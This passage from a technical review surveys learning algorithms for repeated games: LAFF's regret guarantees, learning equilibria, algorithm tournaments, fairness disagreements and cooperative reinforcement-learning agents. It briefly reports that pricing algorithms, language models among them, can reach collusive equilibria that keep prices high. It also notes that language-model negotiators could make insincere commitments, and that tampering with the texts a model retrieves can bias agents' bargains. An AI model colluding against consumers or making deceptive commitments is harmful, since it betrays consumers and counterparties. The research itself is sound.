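Several of the conditions are demanding. LAFF needs the opponent's payoffs to work out what is fair, what is enforceable and how to punish. It also needs a random signal that both players can see. If no bargain is enforceable, as in matching pennies, the egalitarian leader has none to propose and the guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

The game must also be very long. A player's memory includes both players' last K actions and the recent signals, so a game with two actions has 64 possible histories for K = 1 and 1,024 for K = 2. With K = 1, 200,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the regret bound is about 0.26 per round even if its unstated constant is only 1, which is more than Row's security value in Chicken. LAFF can also miss a mild bully because it learns slowly. The theorem covers only opponents that hold LAFF below V by more than a margin η, and η becomes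 small only when the epochs are long.

The adversarial class excludes opponents that profit when LAFF plays safe, so it is narrower than its name suggests. An opponent in the class must earn less than roughly its egalitarian payoff against safe play over every stretch of at least T^(1/4) rounds, which is 22 rounds or more in a game of 200,000. In Chicken, Column can therefore insist in at most a quarter of the rounds in any such stretch. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that the condition is restrictive.

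### The regret experiments

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games, with 50 trials per game and 200,000 rounds per trial. They chose the games from six families that differ in the structure of their equilibria. They used one symmetric and one asymmetric game from each family, except for one family that has no symmetric games. They set V to the enforceable egalitarian payoff.

LAFF played against a Q-learner as the follower that accepts any bargain, a copy of itself as the follower that insists on fairness, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat as the bounded-memory player, and Manipulator as the adversarial player. In most games LAFF's total regret eventually stopped growing, as the theorem predicts. This was also true against tit-for-tat, although that strategy breaks the requirement that a bounded-memory opponent give every action some probability.

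Bully's results also matched the theorem. DiGiovanni and Tewari excluded the four games in which Bully's preferred bargain is the egalitarian solution, because Bully exploits no one there. In the other games, Bully's regret against LAFF grew steadily throughout.

In three games, however, LAFF's own regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds against both the Q-learner and tit-for-tat, opponents it was designed to handle. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect the switching tests. The right allowance depends on quantities that LAFF cannot observe, such as how quickly the opponent learns, so they tuned it on four other games, and those settings may not have carried over. The horizon may also have been too short. A user could not easily have predicted in which games LAFF's regret would keep growing.

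Another case shows the exploitation test overriding a different goal. In a symmetric game called Unfair, Manipulator's payoffs suggest that it was trying to exploit LAFF. LAFF punished it and gave up its low regret against the adversarial class. This is what LAFF should do by its own standard, but it shows that a real algorithm may not stay in the class to which its designers assign it. (In a separate tournament between algorithms, LAFF was also a best reply to itself.)

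### Why no learner can handle every opponent

Better tuning might fix the three games where LAFF does badly, but no design can remove all such failures. Powers and Shoham give an example from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column either always cooperates or plays grim, which defects forever after a single defection. The best response to the cooperator is to defect every round, which earns 5 per round, while the best response to grim is to cooperate every round, which earns 3.

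Row cannot tell the cooperator from grim without defecting once, and against grim that one defection lowers its payoff from 3 to 1 in every later round. If Row never defects, it loses 2 per round against the cooperator. The best it can do is toss a coin at the start to decide whether to test Column, which limits its expected loss to 1 per round against either opponent. A longer game does not reduce this per-round loss, because the test itself causes the damage.

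Powers and Shoham see two ways around this. A designer can rule out unforgiving opponents, for example by assuming that the opponent takes every action with nonzero probability after every history, so that no mistake is permanent. LAFF's theorem relies on this assumption. Alternatively, the designer can set the benchmark to the best average payoff still available after some arbitrary opening moves, so that early exploration doesn't count against the learner. Learning can still be slow under the first solution. If the opponent returns to cooperation with only a small probability in each round, the number of rounds the learner needs to discover this is proportional to the inverse of that probability.

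Crandall's proof that no algorithm can guarantee low disappointment uses a more extreme opponent, which cooperates for the first 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. After that, it keeps cooperating only if the learner's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence, and otherwise it defects forever. An expert that happened to play the sequence could then defect against a cooperator for the rest of the game. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a learner has practically no chance of finding the right one.

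*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that an algorithm can fail to learn to cooperate even with a partner who, unlike these opponents, forgives early mistakes. In the paper's game, two players, Alice and Bob, each pick a number from 1 to N, and Alice earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. Bob's strategy must be "open-ended", which means that if Alice settles permanently on a number, her long-run average payoff depends only on that number, so her earlier mistakes do no lasting harm.

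Alice still has to find out which number is best, and she can learn this only by staying with one until Bob's behaviour settles down. Bob can keep increasing the time this takes. If Alice eventually commits to a number, she may do so before she has seen what the best one would earn. If she never stops exploring, she may never stay with any number for long enough. For every learning algorithm Alice could use, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended Bob against whom she falls short of her best fixed number by at least

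½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

per round, where δ can be as small as one likes. The shortfall can be close to 0.06 with three numbers, 0.32 with ten, and 0.5 with very many.

This result does not apply to earlier guarantees because they assume that Alice can judge each strategy within a number of rounds that is fixed or grows only slowly. Ordinary learners violate this assumption. Suppose Bob best-responds to Alice's average play and she has chosen 1 for 1,000 rounds. If she switches to 2, she must keep choosing it for more than 1,000 rounds before Bob follows, and the wait grows with the length of the game so far.

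LAFF's definition of a follower allows for learners like this one, because the follower's losses while adapting can grow in proportion to the number of rounds before LAFF settled on a strategy. They cannot grow faster than that, so the theorem gives no guarantee against the partners that Loftin and Oliehoek construct, which can slow their adaptation as much as they need to.

The practical importance of this result is less clear. The proof tailors Bob to Alice's algorithm, and few real partners would keep making their cooperation harder to earn without benefiting themselves. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts rationally towards the shared goal. That is plausible when interests coincide, but in Chicken a rational partner may have good reason to slow adaptation. Liu and colleagues instead limit the players' memory. They need this limit because their Repeated Policy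 Regret is the same measure as Loftin and Oliehoek's if players can react to the history in any way. Pedersen and Crandall (2026) still describe adapting to arbitrary unknown partners in general-sum settings as unsolved.

### Restricted Stackelberg responses

LAFF either follows an opponent or punishes it. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) proposes a more gradual compromise, the Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, for a player that has a prediction of its opponent's next move but doesn't fully trust it.

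The player chooses a mixed strategy x to maximise

w·u(x, p) + (1 − w)·u(x, b(x)),

where u is its own payoff, p is the predicted strategy and b(x) is the opponent's best response to x. The weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the player trusts the prediction. The solution must also earn at least the security value minus r against every action the opponent could take, so r is the risk that the player will accept. To find the solution, the player takes each opposing action in turn, finds the best x for which that action is a best response, and keeps the best result. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

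Lowering w protects the player against a selfish opponent, which maximises its own payoff, and lowering r protects against a malicious one, which does as much damage as possible. Damer and Gini illustrate the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has five moves, arranged in a circle in the order rock, Spock, paper, lizard, scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Both players also gain 0.5 if they choose neighbouring moves and lose 0.5 if they choose moves that are further apart. Suppose that the player predicts rock and replies with Spock, which would earn 1.5. A selfish opponent that anticipates this plays paper, and the player loses 0.5. A malicious opponent plays lizard, and the player loses 1.5. With r at 0, the player chooses all five moves equally often and cannot lose on average.

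The limit on risk does not always help in general-sum games. If the opponent has a move that gives the player the same bad payoff no matter what the player does, such as the wrecking move added to the Prisoner's Dilemma earlier, that payoff is the security value. Every strategy then passes the safety test, even at r = 0, and only w limits how much the player trusts its prediction. An older method, Safe Policy Selection, has no equivalent of w and would best-respond to the prediction in such a game.

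Applied to Chicken, the method shows what it lacks compared with LAFF. Suppose that Row predicts that Column will insist. If r is below 1/6, Row cannot insist often enough to make yielding Column's best response, so it yields in every round. If r is 0.25, Row's choice depends on its trust in the prediction:

| Weight on the prediction | Row's strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Always insist |
| Between 2/3 and 7/9 | Insist in two thirds of the rounds |
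| Above 7/9 | Always yield |

Row therefore tries to bully when it doubts the prediction and gives in when it trusts it. This never leads to the fair coin, because the formula contains only Row's payoff and has no term for what Column should be allowed to earn. A Column that keeps insisting makes the prediction more accurate. If Row's trust grows with that accuracy, Column can eventually push w above 7/9, and Row then yields.

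## Choosing a learning algorithm when others choose theirs

LAFF, the algorithm that follows fair opponents and punishes unfair ones, loses payoff whenever it punishes in a game like Chicken. Punishing is worthwhile only if it affects which algorithms other people deploy. To judge whether it does, we have to treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game, in which each user picks an algorithm and receives the payoff it earns.

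### Learning equilibrium

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) argues for this view on the grounds that different designers build different agents. Most research on learning in games had studied where play ends up if everyone uses the same rule. Assuming a shared rule is reasonable for people, but a software designer can deploy whichever algorithm earns the most against the others.

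Let U₁(M, π, ρ) and U₂(M, π, ρ) be the two players' long-run average payoffs in the repeated game M when they use the algorithms π and ρ. The pair (π, ρ) is a learning equilibrium if

U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) and U₂(M, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(M, π, ρ)

for all other algorithms π′ and ρ′, and for every game M in some class. The players don't know at the start which game they are in, so neither may gain by switching algorithms whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

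Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such pairs exist if both players can observe each other's actions and payoffs. Their algorithm has three parts:

1. The players try every combination of actions once, which takes k² rounds if each has k actions.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they have just observed, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on.
3. If one player departs from this plan, even during the first k² rounds, the other plays to minimise the deviator's payoff.

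The punisher may not yet know all the payoffs. It assumes that any combination of actions it hasn't seen would give the deviator nothing, and plays the best punishment under that assumption. Whenever a new combination comes up, it learns the true payoff. There are only k² combinations, so the punishment becomes effective after a number of rounds polynomial in k.

A learning equilibrium can still favor one player. In Chicken, the shared rule might select the equilibrium in which Column insists and Row yields. Row would then earn 0.25 per round in every game of Chicken and could not do better by switching to another algorithm.

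The result also depends on players seeing each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games, of which this is one:

| | Column left | Column right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row up** | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Row down** | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In this game, left is better for Column whatever Row does, so the only equilibrium is up and left, where Row gets 6 and Column gets 9. In the other game Row has the same payoffs, but right is always better for Column, and in the only equilibrium Row plays down and gets 1. If Row can't see Column's payoffs, Column can play right in the first game as if it were in the second. Row then has to play down, which lowers its payoff from 6 to 1 and raises Column's from 9 to 10. Row can't refuse to play down without also refusing when Column really does prefer right.

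A learning equilibrium can also be fragile. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) give an example in which two players each average a payoff of 3, but a single wrong move in the first round leaves both with 0 forever. They therefore define a robust version, in which the algorithms must still be in equilibrium after any finite period of mistakes. They find a family of bidding algorithms with this property for repeated auctions in which bidders learn only the winning bid and how many bidders made it.

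### A tournament between algorithms

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* contains an empirical version of the larger game. DiGiovanni and Tewari played eight algorithms against each other in the same 11 games they used to measure regret, and averaged the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for three of the eight, with the row player's payoff first.

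| | Column uses Bully | Column uses Q-learning | Column uses LAFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row uses Bully** | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.49 |
| **Row uses Q-learning** | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 |
| **Row uses LAFF** | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.74 |

If Column's user deploys LAFF, Row's user earns the most by deploying LAFF too. The same is true with the roles reversed, so LAFF against LAFF is an equilibrium. Bully would earn Row's user only 0.61, because LAFF does not yield to Bully.

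Bully against Q-learning is also an equilibrium. Bully earns Row 0.91 against Q-learning, more than any other algorithm does. Column's user would prefer not to face Bully, but against it Q-learning earns Column 0.63, compared with 0.49 for LAFF and 0.44 for a second Bully. The reverse, in which Column uses Bully and Row uses Q-learning, is a third equilibrium.

The users therefore have to coordinate. If each deploys Bully in the hope that the other will follow, they earn only 0.48 and 0.44. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that users may find it easier to coordinate on LAFF, because they don't have to settle who leads. LAFF is still risky for a user who expects some opponents to use Bully. If every opponent uses either Bully or LAFF, LAFF earns Row more than Q-learning does only when fewer than about 32% of opponents use Bully. For Column the limit is about 36%.

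These equilibria depend on small differences in payoff. Against LAFF, an algorithm called M-Qubed earns Row 0.76, 0.01 less than LAFF does. Against Q-learning, LAFF earns Row 0.90, 0.01 less than Bully does. A different selection of games could reverse either comparison. The test is also weaker than Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition, since it compares each algorithm with only seven alternatives and averages over games. Because of the averaging, a user who knew which game would be played might do better with a different algorithm.

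### The population simulation

DiGiovanni and Tewari also simulated a population of users who move towards successful algorithms. In each generation, an algorithm's fitness is its average tournament score against the current mix of algorithms. Its share of the population changes in proportion to its fitness. LAFF's share, averaged over 1,000 runs, rose to 100%.

The simulation also tests whether LAFF can spread when its opponents' success determines how common they are. The payoffs in the table suggest why it can. Suppose the population contains only Bully and Q-learning, and an algorithm's fitness is the lower of its scores as Row and as Column, the measure DiGiovanni and Tewari used. Bully does well only when it is rare, so the population settles at about 37% Bully, where both algorithms score about 0.70. A newcomer using LAFF would score about 0.71, because it exploits Q-learning almost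 as well as Bully does and loses less against Bully. Once everyone uses LAFF, it scores 0.74, while a lone Q-learner would score 0.66 and a lone Bully 0.61.

Using the lower score assumes that users don't know which side of a game they will be on. A company that only sells does know, and it may not care how its algorithm would do as a buyer. But LAFF can enter the mix of Bully and Q-learning even without this assumption. If fitness is the average of the two scores, LAFF still does slightly better than the mix, by 0.755 to 0.742.

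Other assumptions matter more. Every user draws opponents from the same population, so one group can't specialise in leading while another follows. Users see how well each algorithm does and can replace their own. Nobody writes a new algorithm to exploit LAFF's tests or deploys a version of LAFF with a different standard of fairness.

### Pricing algorithms

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies how sellers who repeatedly set prices choose their algorithms. Each seller chooses a type of pretrained policy and a rule for updating it during play. The paper sorts the policies by how well they do with their training partner and how well they do against an opponent that best-responds to them.

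The paper illustrates the method with the Prisoner's Dilemma. One player starts with tit-for-tat. The other starts with "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. A constant defector can exploit this second policy. In the equilibrium of this small example, the tit-for-tat player keeps its policy fixed, the other player adapts, and the two cooperate.

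In this setting, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, which harms consumers. When sellers had equal costs, Luo and colleagues found at least one collusive equilibrium for each of three kinds of algorithm: Q-learning, language models, and UCB, which favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Q-learners colluded less when the game was shorter, their initial estimates were pessimistic, or their costs differed. UCB policies colluded with their training partners, but a best-responding opponent could often exploit them, so doing well with a familiar partner is poor evidence that an algorithm can withstand an opponent chosen to beat it.

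### When two no-swap-regret learners are stable

No-swap-regret learners can stop an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value, but two users may not both want to deploy them. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) analysed a game in which both players simultaneously announce an algorithm that they must then use. They asked when neither player would gain substantially by switching away from a no-swap-regret learner.

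When two such learners meet, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by replacing every use of one action with another. A player that switches to its best fixed commitment earns its Stackelberg value instead, and no other algorithm does better against a no-swap-regret learner. The pair is therefore stable only if both players already earn their Stackelberg values. Brown and colleagues derive two conditions from this:

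- Some pair of no-swap-regret learners is stable if at least one correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values, and otherwise none is.
- Every such pair is stable only if all correlated equilibria do so.

In Littman and Stone's Assurance game, each player's Stackelberg value is 3, which both get from mutual cooperation. Two learners that settle on mutual cooperation are stable, but two that settle on mutual defection earn 1 each, and either would gain by switching to always cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma every pair is stable, but only because both players defect and neither can do better by committing to a fixed strategy. In Chicken no pair is stable, because each player's Stackelberg value is 1 and no outcome gives the two players more than 1.25 in total.

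Brown and colleagues also proved that in almost all games without a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises, no pair of no-swap-regret learners is stable. For example, suppose Row decides whether to inspect a firm, and Column, the firm, decides whether to cheat:

| | Column complies | Column cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row inspects** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

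Whichever algorithms the two players choose, one of them would gain by switching. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, Row inspects half the time on average, Column cheats half the time, and each earns 1. Either player could do better by committing to a fixed strategy while the other keeps learning. If Row commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, Column's best response is to comply, and Row's payoff rises to almost 1.5. Column could also get almost 1.5 by committing to cheat slightly less than half the time, since Row's best response would then be to trust it.

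The general proof uses the fact that a follower does not need to randomise. If a correlated equilibrium gives a player its Stackelberg value, the equilibrium must consist of outcomes that are best for that player as a leader. In almost all games, each player has only one such outcome. For both players to earn their Stackelberg values, these two outcomes must be the same, so each player is both leader and follower in it. Neither player randomises and both are best-responding, so the outcome is a pure equilibrium, and a game without a pure equilibrium cannot satisfy the condition.

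"Almost all" means that the result holds with probability 1 if we change every payoff by a small random amount. Zero-sum games are an exception. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, but each player's Stackelberg value equals its game value, so a player gains nothing by leading.

*Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) proves that, in every game, each no-swap-regret algorithm is in equilibrium with some opponent that plays close to its best commitment. The opponent already earns the most it can against such a learner, and the learner is best-responding. This is the theoretical counterpart of the pairing of Bully and Q-learning in the tournament. Some ordinary no-regret algorithms lack this property. In at least one game, EXP3, a common no-regret algorithm, is not part of any equilibrium in which players choose their algorithms without randomising.

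Details that a designer might overlook can determine which of two learners ends up following the other. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) describes a no-swap-regret learner that ended up following its opponent, an ordinary no-regret learner, because it was still adapting after the opponent had settled down. According to the paper, one valid approach is to consider learning rates when choosing an algorithm.

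### Does the opponent know it will be punished?

LAFF deters a bully only if the bully's user expects LAFF to punish it, or finds out early enough to switch algorithms. If the user has already deployed a fixed Bully and cannot replace it, punishment only lowers both payoffs. In the tournament, LAFF as Row earned 0.55 against Bully, and Q-learning earned 0.68.

An adaptive opponent can learn about the punishment by experiencing it, but early experience may mislead it. In Chicken, LAFF first learns to yield, and follows the fair coin only after its test detects exploitation. An opponent that insists only briefly could therefore conclude that bullying works. Even an opponent that meets resistance cannot tell at first whether it faces LAFF or a slow learner that will give in later.

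The threat may also not be credible. If Column keeps insisting, Row would earn more by yielding than by following the coin, so Row would be tempted to stop if it could reconsider. The program makes the threat credible if Row's user can't change it during the game and Column knows that. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the pretrained pricing policies they examined, so real algorithms may often lack them.

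Users could deter bullying by making their code public, which would let opponents see that bullying would not work. Opponents would have to read the code before committing to an algorithm of their own. They would also need assurance that the published code is the code being run, and the code would have to be simple enough to predict. But public code also helps bullies. In the tournament, a user playing Row who could announce an algorithm first would earn 0.91 by announcing Bully, because Column's best reply is Q-learning, and only 0.77 by announcing LAFF.

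Language models are hard to inspect in this way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators based on language models could make commitments to each other in terms of values, instead of revealing source code or utility functions. Such commitments would provide little assurance if an agent could make them insincerely, and the paper lists how to assess the integrity of AI negotiators as an open research question.

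Reputation is another source of information. If opponents can see how an algorithm behaved in earlier matches, a few punishments that lower its own payoff may prevent many later demands. In Chicken, one match against a deterred opponent makes up for three matches of equal length spent punishing, so LAFF comes out ahead if more than a quarter of would-be bullies back down. This works only if later opponents can tell that they face the same algorithm. A bully can likewise build a reputation for never backing down.

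A reputation for giving in has the opposite effect. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people proposed fair trades even though nothing in the experiment specifically rewarded fairness. It warns that people may rationally bargain harder once they recognise that they are negotiating with language models that readily concede.

Repeated deployment can replace advance knowledge if users monitor results. A user whose Bully keeps earning 0.61 against LAFF can see that LAFF would earn more and switch to it, as the population simulation assumes. This takes many matches, and the results must reach whoever chooses the algorithm. It helps little in a negotiation that happens only once.

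### Disagreement about fairness

Even if each user knows exactly what the other's algorithm does and both want to deter exploitation, they may disagree about which outcome is fair. If they do, each agent treats the other as departing from a fair agreement and punishes it.

For example, in the concert game described earlier, the players earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose the first player's agent aims for the highest total payoff, which means Bach, and the second player's agent aims for the highest minimum payoff, which means Stravinsky. Each agent is willing to cooperate on its own terms, but if the other departs from them once, it switches permanently to the action that most limits the other's payoff. The agents choose differently in the first round, so the first punishes by always choosing Bach, which limits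 the second player to at most 1, and the second punishes by always choosing Stravinsky, which limits the first player to at most 2. They therefore never choose the same concert, so both players earn 0 in every round.

Stastny and colleagues proved that this can happen in a class of repeated games in which players disagree about the right outcome. In these games, some agents are optimal by their own standards when paired with agents that share those standards, but punish each other forever when their standards differ. Each then earns no more than it could have secured against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. The proof relies on permanent punishment, so it shows that lasting conflict is possible but not that every pair of agents with different standards will reach it.

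A more forgiving agent can still lose a lot. Suppose LAFF is the second player in the concert game and demands its egalitarian payoff of 1.78, while the first player always chooses Bach because that maximises the total. LAFF can earn at most 1 against this opponent, so it treats the opponent as a bully and switches to the egalitarian solution, choosing Bach in only two rounds out of nine. The first player then averages 0.89 and LAFF 0.22. If LAFF had always chosen Bach, they would have averaged 4 and 1.

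### Experiments with conflicting standards

Stastny and colleagues tested how often such failures occur between agents that had trained separately. They used four games:

- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, there is one obvious way to cooperate.
- In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid. A player earns 1 for any coin it collects, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best if each collects only its own.
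- The repeated concert game has two good outcomes and no agreement on which is better.
- In an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, the players can collect "cooperation" coins only by stepping on them together, and these coins benefit one player more. Each player can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour alone. The total is highest if the players take only cooperation coins, while a standard that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin from time to time.

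One kind of agent used the opponent-shaping method LOLA and had no explicit standard of fairness. The other used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which learns one policy that maximises a chosen standard of fairness and another that minimises the opponent's payoff. The agent switches from the first to the second when it detects a departure from its standard.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the concert game and the asymmetric Coin Game, those that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those that didn't generally did much worse. LOLA agents from different runs failed to coordinate in the concert game, even though nobody had given them different standards, because some runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky.

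The table gives the results for amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
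| **First agent: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards of fairness failed in one pairing, scoring 0.12, but scored 0.92 in the reverse pairing. This is probably because each agent in the reverse pairing used the standard that favoured the other player, so neither had much reason to object. Disagreement about fairness is most harmful when each agent's standard favours that agent.

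These agents knew each other's payoffs and had an accurate model of the game. Stastny and colleagues point out that in practice users may have reason to misstate their preferences and may train their agents on different models of the world.

### Accepting a range of standards

The agents in the last row and column of the table use Stastny and colleagues' proposed remedy. Each agent has a set of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. If the opponent's behaviour fits another standard, the agent draws again from its set instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as defection. In the concert game, two agents that accept both standards and choose between them at random agree on half of their draws, so they need two draws on average. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

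This flexibility makes the agent exploitable again. If one agent accepts both standards and the other accepts only the one it prefers, they always end up with the second agent's choice. The decision about how flexible to be therefore has the same structure as Chicken. These are the payoffs in the concert game, leaving out the few rounds before the agents agree:

| | Second player accepts both | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
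|---|---|---|
| **First player accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First player insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Either player does better by insisting if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other accepts both standards. Users therefore benefit from making their agents inflexible when the other agents are flexible.

Better design cannot fully remove this problem. Suppose the second player's agent enforces Stravinsky well enough that the first player's best response is to go along with it. The first player can then earn at most 2, even by insisting on Bach. By the same reasoning, an agent that enforces Bach limits the second player to 1. When these two agents meet, they can earn at most 2 and 1, even if they can communicate. Stastny and colleagues proved a general form of this limit. An agent that exceeds the limit against opponents with other standards must accept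 some deals it could have improved on, or leave its opponent room to profit by deviating.

Users could reduce the conflict by ruling out standards that nobody can defend impartially, and by agreeing on a shared standard before they deploy their agents. Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) studies a related approach with language models. Its agents draw opposing ethical frameworks from classic philosophical texts and must divide resources when no division satisfies every standard of welfare. Earlier work had shown that tampering with the texts a model retrieves can bias its answers. The 2026 results indicate that discussion between agents amplifies this bias, although suitable alignment can counteract it. An opponent that can influence which texts the agents retrieve may therefore be able to shift the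 bargain without making any threat.

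## Training agents that cooperate and resist exploiters

LAFF needs the full payoff table to work out what is fair and how to punish. A grid world or a negotiation has no such table, and no single move there counts as "cooperate" or "defect". An agent has to learn what cooperation is, notice when its partner defects, and respond so that the partner doesn't gain by defecting. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely achieves this, because two agents that each maximise their own reward usually end up defecting against each other.

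### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced amTFT, an early agent of this kind. Stastny and colleagues used a version of it in their experiments on conflicting standards. To build amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich first trained agents against each other with the sum of both payoffs as the reward, which produced cooperative policies. They then repeated the training with each agent's own payoff as the reward, which produced selfish ones.

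In a new game, amTFT starts with its cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by cheating. If the partner takes action a in situation s, amTFT adds

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*),

where a* is the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner. Q is the partner's expected payoff if both players cooperate from then on, which amTFT estimates by simulating the rest of the game. When the total passes a threshold, amTFT plays selfishly for k steps and then cooperates again. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times its gain, for some α above 1. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, an α of 1.5 gives two rounds of punishment.

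Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with three other strategies in the Coin Game, where a player who takes the other's coin gains less than the other loses.

| Strategy | Payoff against a copy | Payoff against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
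| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT gave its partner a reason to cooperate. Grim permanently switches to a selfish policy as soon as the partner takes an action that the cooperative policy would not have taken. But a player can often reach a coin by several equally good routes, so Grim treated harmless moves as defections, even when its partner was a copy of itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided this problem in amTFT by measuring the partner's gain instead of comparing its actions with those of the cooperative policy.

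They also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Against an agent that always cooperated, the new agent learned to take every coin, but against amTFT it learned to take only its own, which left both players better off. This is good evidence that amTFT resists exploitation, because the new agent could have learned to cheat if training had found a way. However, amTFT needs its partner's payoffs and a simulator of the game, and it assumes there is only one way to divide the gains from cooperation.

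### A reward for reciprocating

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, did without the separate punishment policy. Their agent, Reciprocator, learns by ordinary reinforcement learning but gets a bonus for returning favours and injuries. The bonus depends on each player's influence on the other, meaning how far an action raises or lowers the other's expected payoff compared with what the player usually does. Reciprocator keeps a balance B, which is the partner's total influence on Reciprocator minus Reciprocator's total influence on the partner. Its bonus at each step is

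B × (Reciprocator's influence on the partner at that step).

Suppose the partner has raised Reciprocator's expected payoff by 2. If Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected payoff by 1, it earns a bonus of 2, and the balance falls to 1. If the partner had instead lowered Reciprocator's expected payoff by 2, Reciprocator would earn the same bonus by lowering the partner's by 1.

Reciprocator uses many past episodes to learn what its partner usually does. If it used only the latest episode, the partner could defect until defection looked normal and Reciprocator stopped counting it against the partner.

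In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, Reciprocator scored −1.03 against a naive learner, which scored −1.06. M-FOS extorted it slightly, scoring −0.98 to its −1.06.

Reciprocator did worse in a later Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with the usual payoffs, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. It earned 1.55 per round against M-FOS, which earned 2.61, and even a naive learner outscored it by 1.93 to 1.08. They used Reciprocator's released code because it passed their preliminary test in all eight runs, while the published formula failed in all eight. The tournament differs from the earlier, more favourable test in how the players learn and for how long, so Reciprocator's resistance to exploitation may hold only in some settings.

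### Training against a best response

LOLA looks at most a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that optimises for longer may find a weakness. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) found one in POLA, a refinement of LOLA for neural networks. They tested POLA against an opponent that simulates many continuations of the game to find its most profitable move. This opponent earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

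Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains the agent against a "detective", a network that learns to best-respond to whatever policy the agent currently has. Before each move, the detective receives estimates from short simulated games of how the agent would react to each option. The agent learns which of its own actions earn high rewards, and it also changes its policy so that the detective's best response becomes more favourable to the agent.

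This makes the agent a leader that commits to a whole policy and has no reason to be fair. Without correction, BRS learned to defect first and then copy the opponent's last move. Suppose it plays six rounds in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. The best response to both this agent and ordinary tit-for-tat is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last.

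| Agent's policy | Agent's total | Best-responding opponent's total | Total for each of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Defect first, then copy | −7 | −7 | −12 |

Defecting first raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its opponent's by 2, but two agents that do this never cooperate with each other. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore also trained the agent against copies of itself. In a symmetric game, this is equivalent to training two copies to maximise their joint payoff. With this addition, BRS learned ordinary tit-for-tat. Training against the detective teaches the agent to make defection unprofitable, while training against copies keeps it from demanding too much.

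In the Coin Game, BRS averaged 0.33 against a copy of itself, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earn, while POLA averaged 0.23. The simulating opponent did best by cooperating fully with BRS. But BRS retaliated less strongly than POLA. Against a player that took every coin, BRS earned −0.11, while POLA earned −0.03 and an unconditional cooperator earned −0.31. The BRS averages come from only three training runs, and the simulating opponent only approximates a true best response.

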